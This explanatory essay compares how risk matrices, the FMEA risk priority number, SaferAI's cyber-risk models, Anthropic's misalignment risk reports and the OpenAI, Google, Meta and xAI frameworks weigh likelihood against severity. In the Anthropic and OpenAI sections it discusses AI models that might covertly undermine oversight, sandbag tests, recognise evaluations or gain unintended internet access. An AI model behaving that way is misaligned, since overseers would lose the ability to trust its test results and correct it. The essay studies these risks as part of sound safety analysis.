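Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on twelve infections that donated blood can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between likelihood and severity was −0.81. The green cells held risks that differed a thousandfold, but the matrix put the real infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a larger calculated risk than any infection rated low. They found a reversal only after adding four artificial data points from a curve they had fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in scope, and that a matrix should "inform,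 but not drive" decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small, it included no high risks, and the researchers assigned the severities themselves.

Cox's other complaints are about how people use the ratings. Spending $10 million to cut the probability of B's catastrophe by 90% saves more expected lives than spending it to halve the probability of A's accident. But on the five-by-five grid, spending it on A lowers A's score from 5 to 4, while spending it on B leaves B's score unchanged because B was already in the lowest likelihood band. A manager who is trying to lower scores will therefore fund A.

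Severity is also ambiguous when an event could turn out in several ways. Suppose an attack would kill 500 people 99% of the time and a million people 1% of the time. The usual death toll belongs in band 1, the average (about 10,500) in band 3 and the worst case in band 5. With a likelihood rank of 3, the attack scores 3, 9 or 15 depending on which toll the assessor uses, and each choice is defensible.

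### How the car industry gave up a product of ranks

For decades, engineers have scored risks by multiplying three ranks. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the ways a part or process can fail and ranks each failure from 1 to 10 on how serious its effect is (severity), how often its cause arises (occurrence), and how likely it is to go undetected (detection). Multiplying the ranks gives the *risk priority number*, between 1 and 1,000, and the team works down from the highest. FMEA dates from 1949 and first appeared in an American military standard. Barsalou (2022) writes in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

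Barsalou gives an example that shows the weakness. A failure that threatens somebody's life gets a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and, because the company has excellent checks, a detection rating of 2. A flaw that customers would hardly notice gets a severity of 2, an occurrence of 6 and a detection rating of 10. Both have a risk priority number of 120. Some customers still require suppliers to fix everything above a set number, a practice that experts cited by Barsalou advise against.

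In 2019 the car industry's American and German associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that dropped the number. In their slides about the change, AIAG and VDA (2019) object that the number gives all three factors equal weight and doesn't distinguish between the combinations that multiply to 80. There are 21 such combinations, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

The replacement, called *Action Priority*, is a lookup table. The team looks up the failure's severity, then its occurrence, then its detection, and reads off a priority of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must make an improvement or explain in writing why the current measures are enough. A low priority requires nothing. In Barsalou's example, the life-threatening failure gets a high priority and the barely noticeable flaw gets a low one.

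Severity has the most influence on priority in this table but does not determine it alone, so the table is not a lexical ordering. A failure with a severity of 8 and the lowest occurrence rating gets a low priority however hard it is to detect. The table also ranks how urgent it is to act, not how large the risk is. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for the same kind of analysis, also introduced the method, though Barsalou notes that it still lets companies use the old number.

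Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. If a company had been fixing everything with a risk priority number of 100 or more, switching to Action Priority and fixing all high and medium items would leave its workload unchanged. Fixing only the high items would reduce it. This suggests that companies could adopt the severity-first table without taking on more work. It doesn't show that the table makes cars safer, because the combinations did not come from real products and Barsalou counted the failures that would need action, not the accidents this would prevent. The argument for the change rests on cases like the two 120s, which are convincing without the simulation.

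### Scores for AI

Six years after the handbook appeared, a product of three factors turned up in AI. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which is NVIDIA's safety framework, score each hazard from 1 to 64:

$$\text{risk}=\text{frequency}\times(\text{duration}+\text{speed of onset})\times(\text{detectability}+\text{predictability})$$

Frequency runs from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). Each of the other four ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2, so each bracket totals between 1 and 4. Permanent harms score higher than temporary ones, and sudden harms score higher than gradual ones.

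The severity bracket doesn't include the number of people harmed. If the accidents of A, B and C are equally permanent, sudden and hard to foresee, their scores differ only because of frequency. A then gets 4 for frequency and B gets 1, so B's final score is a quarter of A's, although B's accident would kill 10,000 times as many people. The framework's worked example also doesn't follow the formula. It gives disinformation an initial score of 49, but the closest score that the permitted ratings can produce is 48.

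NVIDIA's risk score matters less than its formula suggests. Simkin and colleagues write that the exact size of a risk is not very informative and that comparisons between models and types of risk are more useful. The level of approval a model needs depends on a separate category from 1 to 5, which is the highest of its ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model would automatically be in category 5 and need a detailed assessment approved by an independent committee, regardless of its risk scores. NVIDIA said in the framework, which applies from August 2025, that it was not developing such models.

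A more careful scheme comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries that breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. For AI misuse, the steps might be that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Because the evidence is thin, assessors choose a band at each step and explain their reasoning in writing. A spreadsheet then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9 for each complete scenario. These are some of the rows:

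| Chance in the period assessed | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The levels are not products of ranks, and those in the last column, for the worst outcomes, are deliberately high. An event that would kill half a billion people gets a 6 even at odds of 1 in 50 million. Over one year, though, A and C get a 5 and B gets only a 4, the same level as a 1 in 50 chance of a single death, even though B's expected harm is 500 times larger. This is partly because the severity bands are so wide. They widen from a factor of about 20 at the bottom to more than 140 for the band that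 starts at 3.5 million deaths. B's million deaths fall in the band below that one, and with 4 million deaths B would get a 6.

The likelihood scale also has a gap. The second-lowest band ends at 1 in 100 million, and the lowest, which always gives level 0, begins at 1 in a trillion. An event with a 1 in a billion chance of killing 500 million people falls between them. Rounding its likelihood up gives level 6, and rounding it down gives level 0.

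Wisakanto and colleagues rate a whole model by the highest level that any of its scenarios received. This avoids the main danger of averaging, which is that many minor risks can dilute a serious one, but a model with one scenario at level 5 gets the same overall rating as a model with fifty. A companion table counts the scenarios in each cell, which helps if decision-makers look at it. Users of the framework decide what level is acceptable. The spreadsheet was still an early version in initial user testing, and its makers warn that the results will be imprecise and not perfectly reproducible.

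### When a matrix is good enough

People defend matrices as quick, easy to read and usable without accident statistics. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, says that matrices are fairly easy to use and rank risks rapidly. It also says that ratings vary significantly between raters and that users can't add risks together.

Scores and matrices are quick to use and easy to read, which helps in a first sorting, when a team has a hundred hazards and time to study ten. If every band spans a factor of ten and the designer adds the ranks, a risk whose total is at least 2 higher than another's always has the greater expected harm. This guarantee fails for the open-ended bands at the edges of the grid, where the catastrophes that frontier AI thresholds are meant to prevent belong.

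Filling in a matrix requires rough estimates, so the claim that matrices need no data is only half true. An assessor who picks the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has roughly estimated a probability. Combining that estimate with a toll of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths gives an expected harm of 1 to 100 deaths a year. Reporting that range takes one more line than reporting a 6, but it shows uncertainty that scores tend to hide. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can give a false sense of precision. When the range is too wide to be useful, the memo by Caputo and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends working through scenarios systematically instead. A matrix can't replace that work, though it can organise the results.

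Colouring the cells by judgement makes a matrix more useful for setting thresholds. In each severity column, the lowest red cell marks the lowest likelihood that the designer refuses to accept for harm of that size. A regulator could colour B's cell red and A's yellow. Cox's result means that this colouring can't come from expected harm, so the regulator would have to defend it openly as a decision to treat mass death more strictly. On the five-by-five grid, B's cell would also stay red even if safeguards cut the chance of its event to 1 in a billion, because the bottom band covers every likelihood below 1 in 10,000. The regulator would have to add more bands below that and decide in which of them a risk of a million deaths becomes acceptable.

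## How well expected harm from AI can be estimated

The probabilities and death tolls for releases A, B and C were given. For a real model, someone has to estimate them, and even a risk matrix needs a rough guess at both. Researchers linked to SaferAI, whose staff rated the companies' frameworks, have made numerical estimates of the risk from AI-assisted cybercrime, where there are past attacks to count. There are almost no past cases to count for misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. Anthropic has written a formula for the expected harm from misalignment, but filled it in with words instead of numbers.

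### A cyberattack as a chain of estimates

Murray and colleagues describe the SaferAI method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They take it from older safety-critical industries and divide the work into building scenarios, which means tracing how a hazard leads to a harm, and putting numbers on them. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett and colleagues use the method to build nine models of cyber risk. They work in six steps:

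1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Split each attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, from threat-intelligence data, past cases and expert review. This is the baseline.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how much an AI model would help an attacker. The main ones are scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two standard sets of hacking tasks.
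5. Estimate how a given score would change each number in the baseline. The researchers call the change *uplift*.
6. Turn the estimates into probability distributions and combine them by simulation.

An invented example shows what the chain does. Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack 50 hospitals a year. An attack has a 20% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of reaching the important systems, then a 50% chance of locking them before anybody reacts. A successful attack costs $2 million. The expected damage, in millions of dollars a year, is

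$$20\times 50\times(0.2\times 0.5\times 0.5)\times 2=100$$

Now suppose experts think that a model with a certain benchmark score would draw in 10 more groups, raise each group's attacks to 60 a year, and raise the chances at the first two stages to 30% and 60%:

$$30\times 60\times(0.3\times 0.6\times 0.5)\times 2=324$$

No single estimate rose by more than half, but the expected damage more than tripled. The increase of $224 million a year is the model's marginal risk compared with a world without AI.

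Splitting the attack into stages like this makes the estimate easier to challenge. A sceptic can dispute the 60% and leave the rest alone, and a developer can see which stage a safeguard would have to block. But errors multiply across stages, just as uplifts do. Release B's yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 could come from a chain of five stages with a 1 in 10 chance each. If the experts put every stage too low by a factor of two, the true probability is 32 times higher, and B's expected harm is 320 deaths a year instead of 10. If the twofold errors are unrelated and equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly cancel, and the overall error is typically about fivefold. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the experts tend to err in the same direction.

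### Who supplies the numbers

For one scenario, Barrett and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the uplift in a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. This is slow, and nine risk models with several stages each need many estimates, so the researchers also tested using language models in place of the experts. One human expert checked all the resulting uplift values for implausible ones.

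That seems a reasonable experiment but a weak basis for a threshold. A reviewer can catch figures that look wrong but could miss wrong figures that look plausible. Simulated experts that learned from much the same security literature may share its blind spots, and if they do, agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. The baselines have a similar weakness because only one specialist reviewed each.

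The simulation is the strongest part of the method. Jackson and colleagues explain that the researchers fit Beta distributions to the experts' estimates. A Beta distribution is a curve over the range from 0 to 1, narrow for a confident expert and wide for an unsure one. For example, the Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8 roughly represents the estimate of an expert who expects a stage to succeed 20% of the time and is 90% sure that the true figure lies between 4% and 43%. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each stage from its curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a distribution of possible risk, so a regulator can read off the mean, which a single best estimate tends to understate.

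The simulation still has to represent what the stages have in common. Take three stages that all have the curve just described. If it draws them independently, the average chance that all three succeed is 0.2 cubed, or 0.8%. If instead one unknown (the attackers' skill, say) makes all three equally easy or hard, the average is

$$E[X^3]=\frac{2\cdot 3\cdot 4}{10\cdot 11\cdot 12}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8%, more than twice as high, although the estimate for each stage is the same as before. A *Bayesian network*, the form in which Barrett and colleagues record their baselines, can represent such links. It is a diagram of the factors in a risk, with arrows showing which ones affect which.

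### What a count of past attacks leaves out

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an established framework for estimating cyber risk called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). FAIR also uses simulation, and it reports expected losses in dollars so that a company can treat hacking like any other business risk. According to the same paper, these estimates are hard to make even without AI because data are scarce, the field changes quickly, and an attack on one system can spread to others.

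Averages are least reliable when one attack can spread to many organisations. In the hospital example with AI, 162 attacks succeed in a year. Suppose 1 in 1,000 successful attacks gets into a shared supplier and hits 5,000 organisations instead of one. The expected damage is then about six times as high, but in 85% of years no attack spreads this way and the record matches the original model. This is the same heavy tail described in the discussion of Pareto distributions, and here it appears in the kind of risk with the best data.

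Experts can estimate how much more dangerous a model is if it solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks rather than 30%. But once models solve nearly all the tasks, their scores hardly rise, while the danger can keep growing. Someone then has to find a harder benchmark and ask experts for new estimates.

Murray and colleagues write that quantitative risk modelling for AI "is still in its infancy". The method could probably support a ceiling on expected damage from frequent crimes with a recorded baseline, provided the ceiling applies to the mean of a wide distribution. Release A's accident is of this kind. Release B's accident has no record from which to build a baseline, so every number in the risk model would be a matter of opinion.

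### Anthropic's sum of products

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every few months under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The February 2026 *Risk Report* explains in a footnote that if sabotage by AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. For a catastrophe with probability *p* and harm *D*, sabotage would add 0.5*pD*. This ratio is the same for any *p* and *D*, so it can help the company rank its priorities, but it can't show whether the total expected harm is acceptable.

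Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 goes further. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one called Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. The report defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In symbols chosen here for convenience, that total has three parts:

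$$H=H_{\text{covered}}+H_{\text{other}}+H_{\text{engineered}}$$

The covered part is harm from misalignment that nobody intended and that follows one of eight routes listed in the report. The "other" part is unintended too but takes some route not on the list. The engineered part comes from misalignment that somebody has planted on purpose. Anthropic then divides the covered part by kind of misalignment, and writes each kind as a product:

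$$H_{\text{covered}}=\sum_{k} P_k\,D_k\,U_k$$

Here *P* is the probability that misalignment of kind *k* occurs, *D* the expected harm if it does, and *U* the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. There are three kinds. Misalignment is *known* if the company has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is *pervasive* if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, and *context-dependent* if it needs conditions so narrow that testing could plausibly miss them. With the report's claims in their places, the formula looks like this:

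| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High (Anthropic has seen examples) | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, together with harm | Low, together with probability | Low |

Mowshowitz agrees that both steps are true by definition and calls them accounting identities, but he doesn't know how anybody would add up the harm from individual computations or what to do with the sum. That is a fair complaint about measurement, but writing the identity down is still useful because it makes a gap in the argument easy to see.

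Anthropic apparently gives no rating for the middle row, how much harm pervasive misalignment would do. The report counts misalignment as severe if it could contribute to one of the eight routes, which sets a minimum but no maximum. If "very low" means 0.001 and "somewhat low" means 0.3, their product is 0.0003. Expected deaths are then 300 if the harm is a million deaths, and 2.4 million if it is the death of everyone alive. Rating the other two factors can't make up for leaving this one out. Anthropic could reply that any such harm would be catastrophic, so its argument rests on the low probability. But the argument would then amount to a limit on probability, and the multiplication would add little.

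Likelihoods given in words are also hard to multiply. If "low" means 1% to 10%, the product of three low factors could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so Anthropic's own phrase for the result has to cover a range at least that wide.

The last factor is easy to misjudge even with good data, because it is a fraction of harm, not of incidents. For example, if safeguards stop nine incidents that would each do one unit of damage but miss a tenth incident that does 91 units, they have stopped 90% of incidents but only 9% of the harm.

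### One assumption under several factors

Most of the ratings depend on the report's Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In many of the later claims, Anthropic argues that it looked for a certain kind of misalignment, did not find it, and would have found it if it were there. If the models can hide what they are doing, the last part of this argument fails for several factors at once. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many other claims would fail if Claim 1 did, and lists stronger covert capabilities as the first limitation.

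The cost of a shared assumption is easy to work out. Let three factors each be 0.1, so that their product is 0.001. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assumption behind all three is false, and that all three are then 1:

$$0.95\times 0.1^3+0.05\times 1^3\approx 0.051$$

The result is about 50 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the 5%. Adding more factors with the same foundation doesn't help. For *n* factors of size *f* and a probability ε (epsilon) that the assumption is false, the expected product is

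$$(1-\varepsilon)f^n+\varepsilon$$

which can never fall below ε. Six factors of 0.1 seem to give 1 in a million, but with the same 5% doubt the answer is still about 1 in 20. For the doubt to contribute no more than the original three-factor product, Anthropic would have to be 99.9% sure of the assumption.

This doubt has to enter once, for the calculation as a whole. A Bayesian network would do this with a single node for covert capabilities and arrows from it to every factor that depends on it. Raising each factor separately still gives too low a result. The average value of each factor becomes 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.145, and multiplying three of these gives 0.003. That is about 17 times too low, because the multiplication treats the factors as independent when they go wrong together.

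The 5% is invented, and the example exaggerates Anthropic's problem. A model that could hide its behaviour might have nothing to hide, and some safeguards would work against it anyway. If each of the three factors rose only to 0.5 when the assumption failed, the result would be about 0.007, or seven times the original figure. That would still move a risk up by most of a band on a scale where each band spans a factor of ten.

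Lowering the 5% takes evidence about the assumption itself. Suppose a model without covert capabilities has a 95% chance of passing an alignment test. If a model with covert capabilities is equally likely to pass, a pass leaves the doubt at 5%. If it would pass only half the time, a pass reduces the doubt to 2.7%. Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models are bad at disguising their actions and at complicated reasoning they don't write down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, because it learned only from a later review that models had unintended internet access during an evaluation.

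He makes a related objection to the "somewhat low" in the table. The company is unlikely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. In the formula, *U* has to be the fraction unmitigated *given that* the misalignment exists and nobody has found it. Safeguards that usually work well may not work well in that situation.

The part of the total labelled "other" has no likelihood or severity estimates to multiply. Anthropic argues that this part is small on the grounds that it thought carefully about how misalignment could do damage and arrived at eight routes. Mowshowitz answers that a company can't treat the eight dangers it has prepared for as a fair sample of those it hasn't thought of. SaferAI's method has the same problem. Murray and colleagues aim to map all the possible scenarios for a model, but no one can check that such a list is complete, and an expected-harm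 sum counts any missing outcome as zero.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August it rated the corresponding risk "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reasoned that the report's claims together make the risk it covers very low, but called the risk low "due to increased uncertainty".

Adjusting upward is right, because doubt about a small probability raises the mean, as the analysts with 10% credence in 1 in 1,000 found. But Anthropic made the correction by hand after applying the formula, and one verbal step is an odd size for it. Depending on what the words mean, a step could be a factor of two or a factor of a hundred, and the arithmetic above suggests that a factor of a hundred is possible.

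Mowshowitz noticed another, simpler reason for the change. The report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, so it can't be "very low".

The two ratings also rest on different definitions of sabotage. February's included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes setting, while August's covers misaligned behaviour but not honest mistakes. The rating rose even though the definition had narrowed, so the change probably understates how much Anthropic's view had shifted.

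The August report's core threats are misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among them, which is odd given the SaferAI work, because researchers' numerical models are most developed for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

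### What METR accepted and what it didn't

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of these assessments in 2026. It agreed with the overall rating each time but criticised the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible" for the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, but judged several of the supporting claims weak.

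METR raised more serious objections in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The section covered the risk that models automate research, in AI or another field, and speed it up so much that the balance of power shifts or people lose control. Anthropic had rated this risk very low in February, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In presenting the results, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

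A hypothetical survey shows which of these faults matters most. If 20 employees are asked whether a model could replace a colleague and all 20 say no, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. If one of the 20 left the question blank and the other 19 said no, the figure is 15%, so the miscount changes little. The small sample matters more. So does the difference between what the survey asks and the risk being estimated, because even a perfect survey of what employees think a model can do would not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

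METR also noted that Anthropic's argument considered full automation of research but not the substantial speedup a model could provide well before that point, which could also contribute to the danger. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

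The October review covered misalignment, the subject of the formula. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

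The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also reads the review as agreeing with the report's result but questioning its method.

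If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the product is small mainly because *D* is small, meaning that the models can't yet do enough damage. The ratings for *P* and *U*, which take up much of the report, are the ones METR trusts least. An estimate like that can be correct in July and badly wrong after the next large jump in ability, and no one could tell from the formula, because *P* and *U* would look the same as before.

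The agreement on the word "low" also tells us little about the size of the risk, because two assessors could both use the word even if their expected-harm figures differed a hundredfold. Since METR had access to non-public material and was willing to criticise, the agreement is some evidence that the models of July 2026 were not about to cause a disaster, but not that anybody could tell whether a model was above or below a ceiling of, say, 10 expected deaths a year.

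In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report and draws on much greater access to Anthropic's internal data than METR had before. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company had defined by what its models can do.

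## Capability thresholds as separate gates

The early warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed by July is a sharp acceleration of AI research by the company's models, and reaching it triggers duties. It doesn't specify a probability or a death toll. Most developers' safety frameworks rely on thresholds of this kind, which a company can apply without estimating expected harm.

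To build one, a developer chooses a severe harm, say a deliberately started epidemic that kills a million people. It works out which ability would-be attackers lack and could get from a model, such as the practical laboratory skill of a trained specialist. It designs a test for that ability. Then it writes down what has to happen if a model passes the test, which may be certain safeguards before release or a halt until those safeguards exist. In symbols, the developer may

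$$\text{proceed if}\quad c<c^{*}\quad\text{or}\quad m\ge m^{*}$$

where *c* is the model's tested ability, *c*\* the threshold, *m* the strength of its safeguards and *m*\* the required standard. Severity enters once, when the developer chooses the harm. Likelihood mostly drops out. The developer needs some reason to think the harm possible, but the rule is the same whether ten groups in the world would attempt it or none.

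Suppose a regulator sets a gate for any ability that could lead to thousands of deaths, and a test can detect the abilities behind the accidents of A, B and C. B (a million deaths) and C (10,000) then need safeguards before release. A (100 deaths) can be released without them, although its accident will probably happen within the decade. If the regulator lowers the threshold to more than 50 deaths, the figure in California's law, all three need safeguards.

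The rule requires the same safeguards for B at any probability, even if the chance of its event were 1 in 10 a year and expected harm were 100,000 deaths a year instead of 10. But B's developer also gains nothing by arguing that the chance is 1 in a billion. The main attraction of a gate is that it doesn't depend on estimates of such small probabilities, which can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

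### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI gate

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has five tests that a risk must pass before the company tracks it:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: a test exists, or OpenAI can build one, that closely tracks the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or the damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
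- *Net new*: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

Three areas passed: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model is *High* if it could amplify existing paths to severe harm, for instance by giving people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making known biological weapons. It is *Critical* if it could open new paths, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can therefore proceed once it has written the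 standard and judged that the model meets it. This is how it was able to release Astra, which has a Critical ability, and still keep to its framework.

Requiring a danger to be measurable keeps the framework practical, since a gate can't be applied without a test. But it also means that a danger can stay outside the gates because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI put sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards on a separate list of research topics, and both abilities could make its other tests misleading.

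Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, defines *critical capability levels* as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths if it had no safeguards. The current version, 3.1, published in April, added lower *tracked capability levels* for significant harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the tracked level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. It reaches the critical level if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

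That phrase is surprising in a capability threshold because tests can show that a model helps a novice through a difficult procedure, but expected harm also depends on how many novices would try and what would happen if they succeeded. Google has in effect included a product of likelihood and severity in the gate's definition, without giving a figure for either.

The rules are even looser for what happens after a model reaches a level. A model that reaches none counts as acceptable without further estimates. Google may give outsiders access to a model that reaches a misuse level if it judges the residual risk acceptable. It considers, among other things, how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, what other public models can do, and how often similar events have happened and how severe they were. At a critical level, Google also requires a *safety case*, a structured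 argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The framework calls for assessing safeguards "holistically" and in proportion to the expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

So likelihood still affects the decision after the gate. If the record suggests that few people attempt a certain kind of misuse, Google may accept weaker safeguards against it. That is reasonable risk management, but a gate is supposed to rule out exactly this kind of offset. The critical level guarantees an assessment but doesn't determine its outcome. For misuse, it also doesn't use the same test of residual risk to restrict further development or use inside the company.

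Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and describes threat scenarios that could produce them. Meta then asks how much a model contributes to a scenario. If the model would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting, the level is critical and Meta stops development. If the model gives significant help but doesn't enable the whole scenario, the level is high and Meta doesn't release it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. This comes closer to describing harm than an ability test alone does, because the scenario includes an attacker and a target. But the framework assumes the attacker exists and sets no probability at which a scenario becomes too likely.

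xAI has more numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 focuses, for misuse, on requests that carry a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. (Release A, at exactly 100 deaths, would just escape.) The company doesn't multiply these quantities by anything. Its release criteria are pass marks on tests of behaviour. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure.

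A pass mark of 1 in 20 is easy to check, but it is unclear how it relates to a hundred deaths. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 14 phrasings of a question would have a 51% chance of getting an answer. The pass mark also doesn't measure whether that answer would lead to any deaths.

| Framework | What it gates | Figure for severity | What it leaves to judgement |
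|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Abilities at High and Critical | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Google, April 2026 | Abilities at tracked and critical levels | None in the level definitions | Residual risk, "holistically" |
| Meta, 2025 | Contribution to a threat scenario | None; outcomes described in words | What counts as significant help, and as mitigated |
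| xAI, August 2025 | Rates of harmful or dishonest answers | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | What counts as non-trivial risk |

None of the four has the company multiply a probability by a severity and compare the result with a ceiling. Only Google's uses the language of expected harm to define a level, and it doesn't specify how much expected harm would be unacceptable.

### Anthropic: from fixed rules to a strong argument

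Anthropic's policy began as the clearest example of a gate. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the September 2023 version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of ability with the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

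The early rules also required Anthropic to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms), so that a test would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous one. This proved hard. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it finished one round of testing three days late.

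Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the link between abilities and safeguards but dropped the sixfold buffer, because testing methods were not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was an improvement in one respect, because it put the burden of proof on the developer instead of relying on a fixed test that can go out of date and let a dangerous model through.

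The same version removed the threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without people. This ability no longer triggered stronger safeguards and became a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. Anthropic now believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the stronger standard. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In May, version 2.2 narrowed one security standard so that it no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

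By February 2026 the lower of the two research thresholds, the full automation of entry-level research, was becoming difficult to use. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, though its policy required one only for models past the threshold. This was a sensible response to an unclear test result, but it meant that the company's actions no longer depended on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

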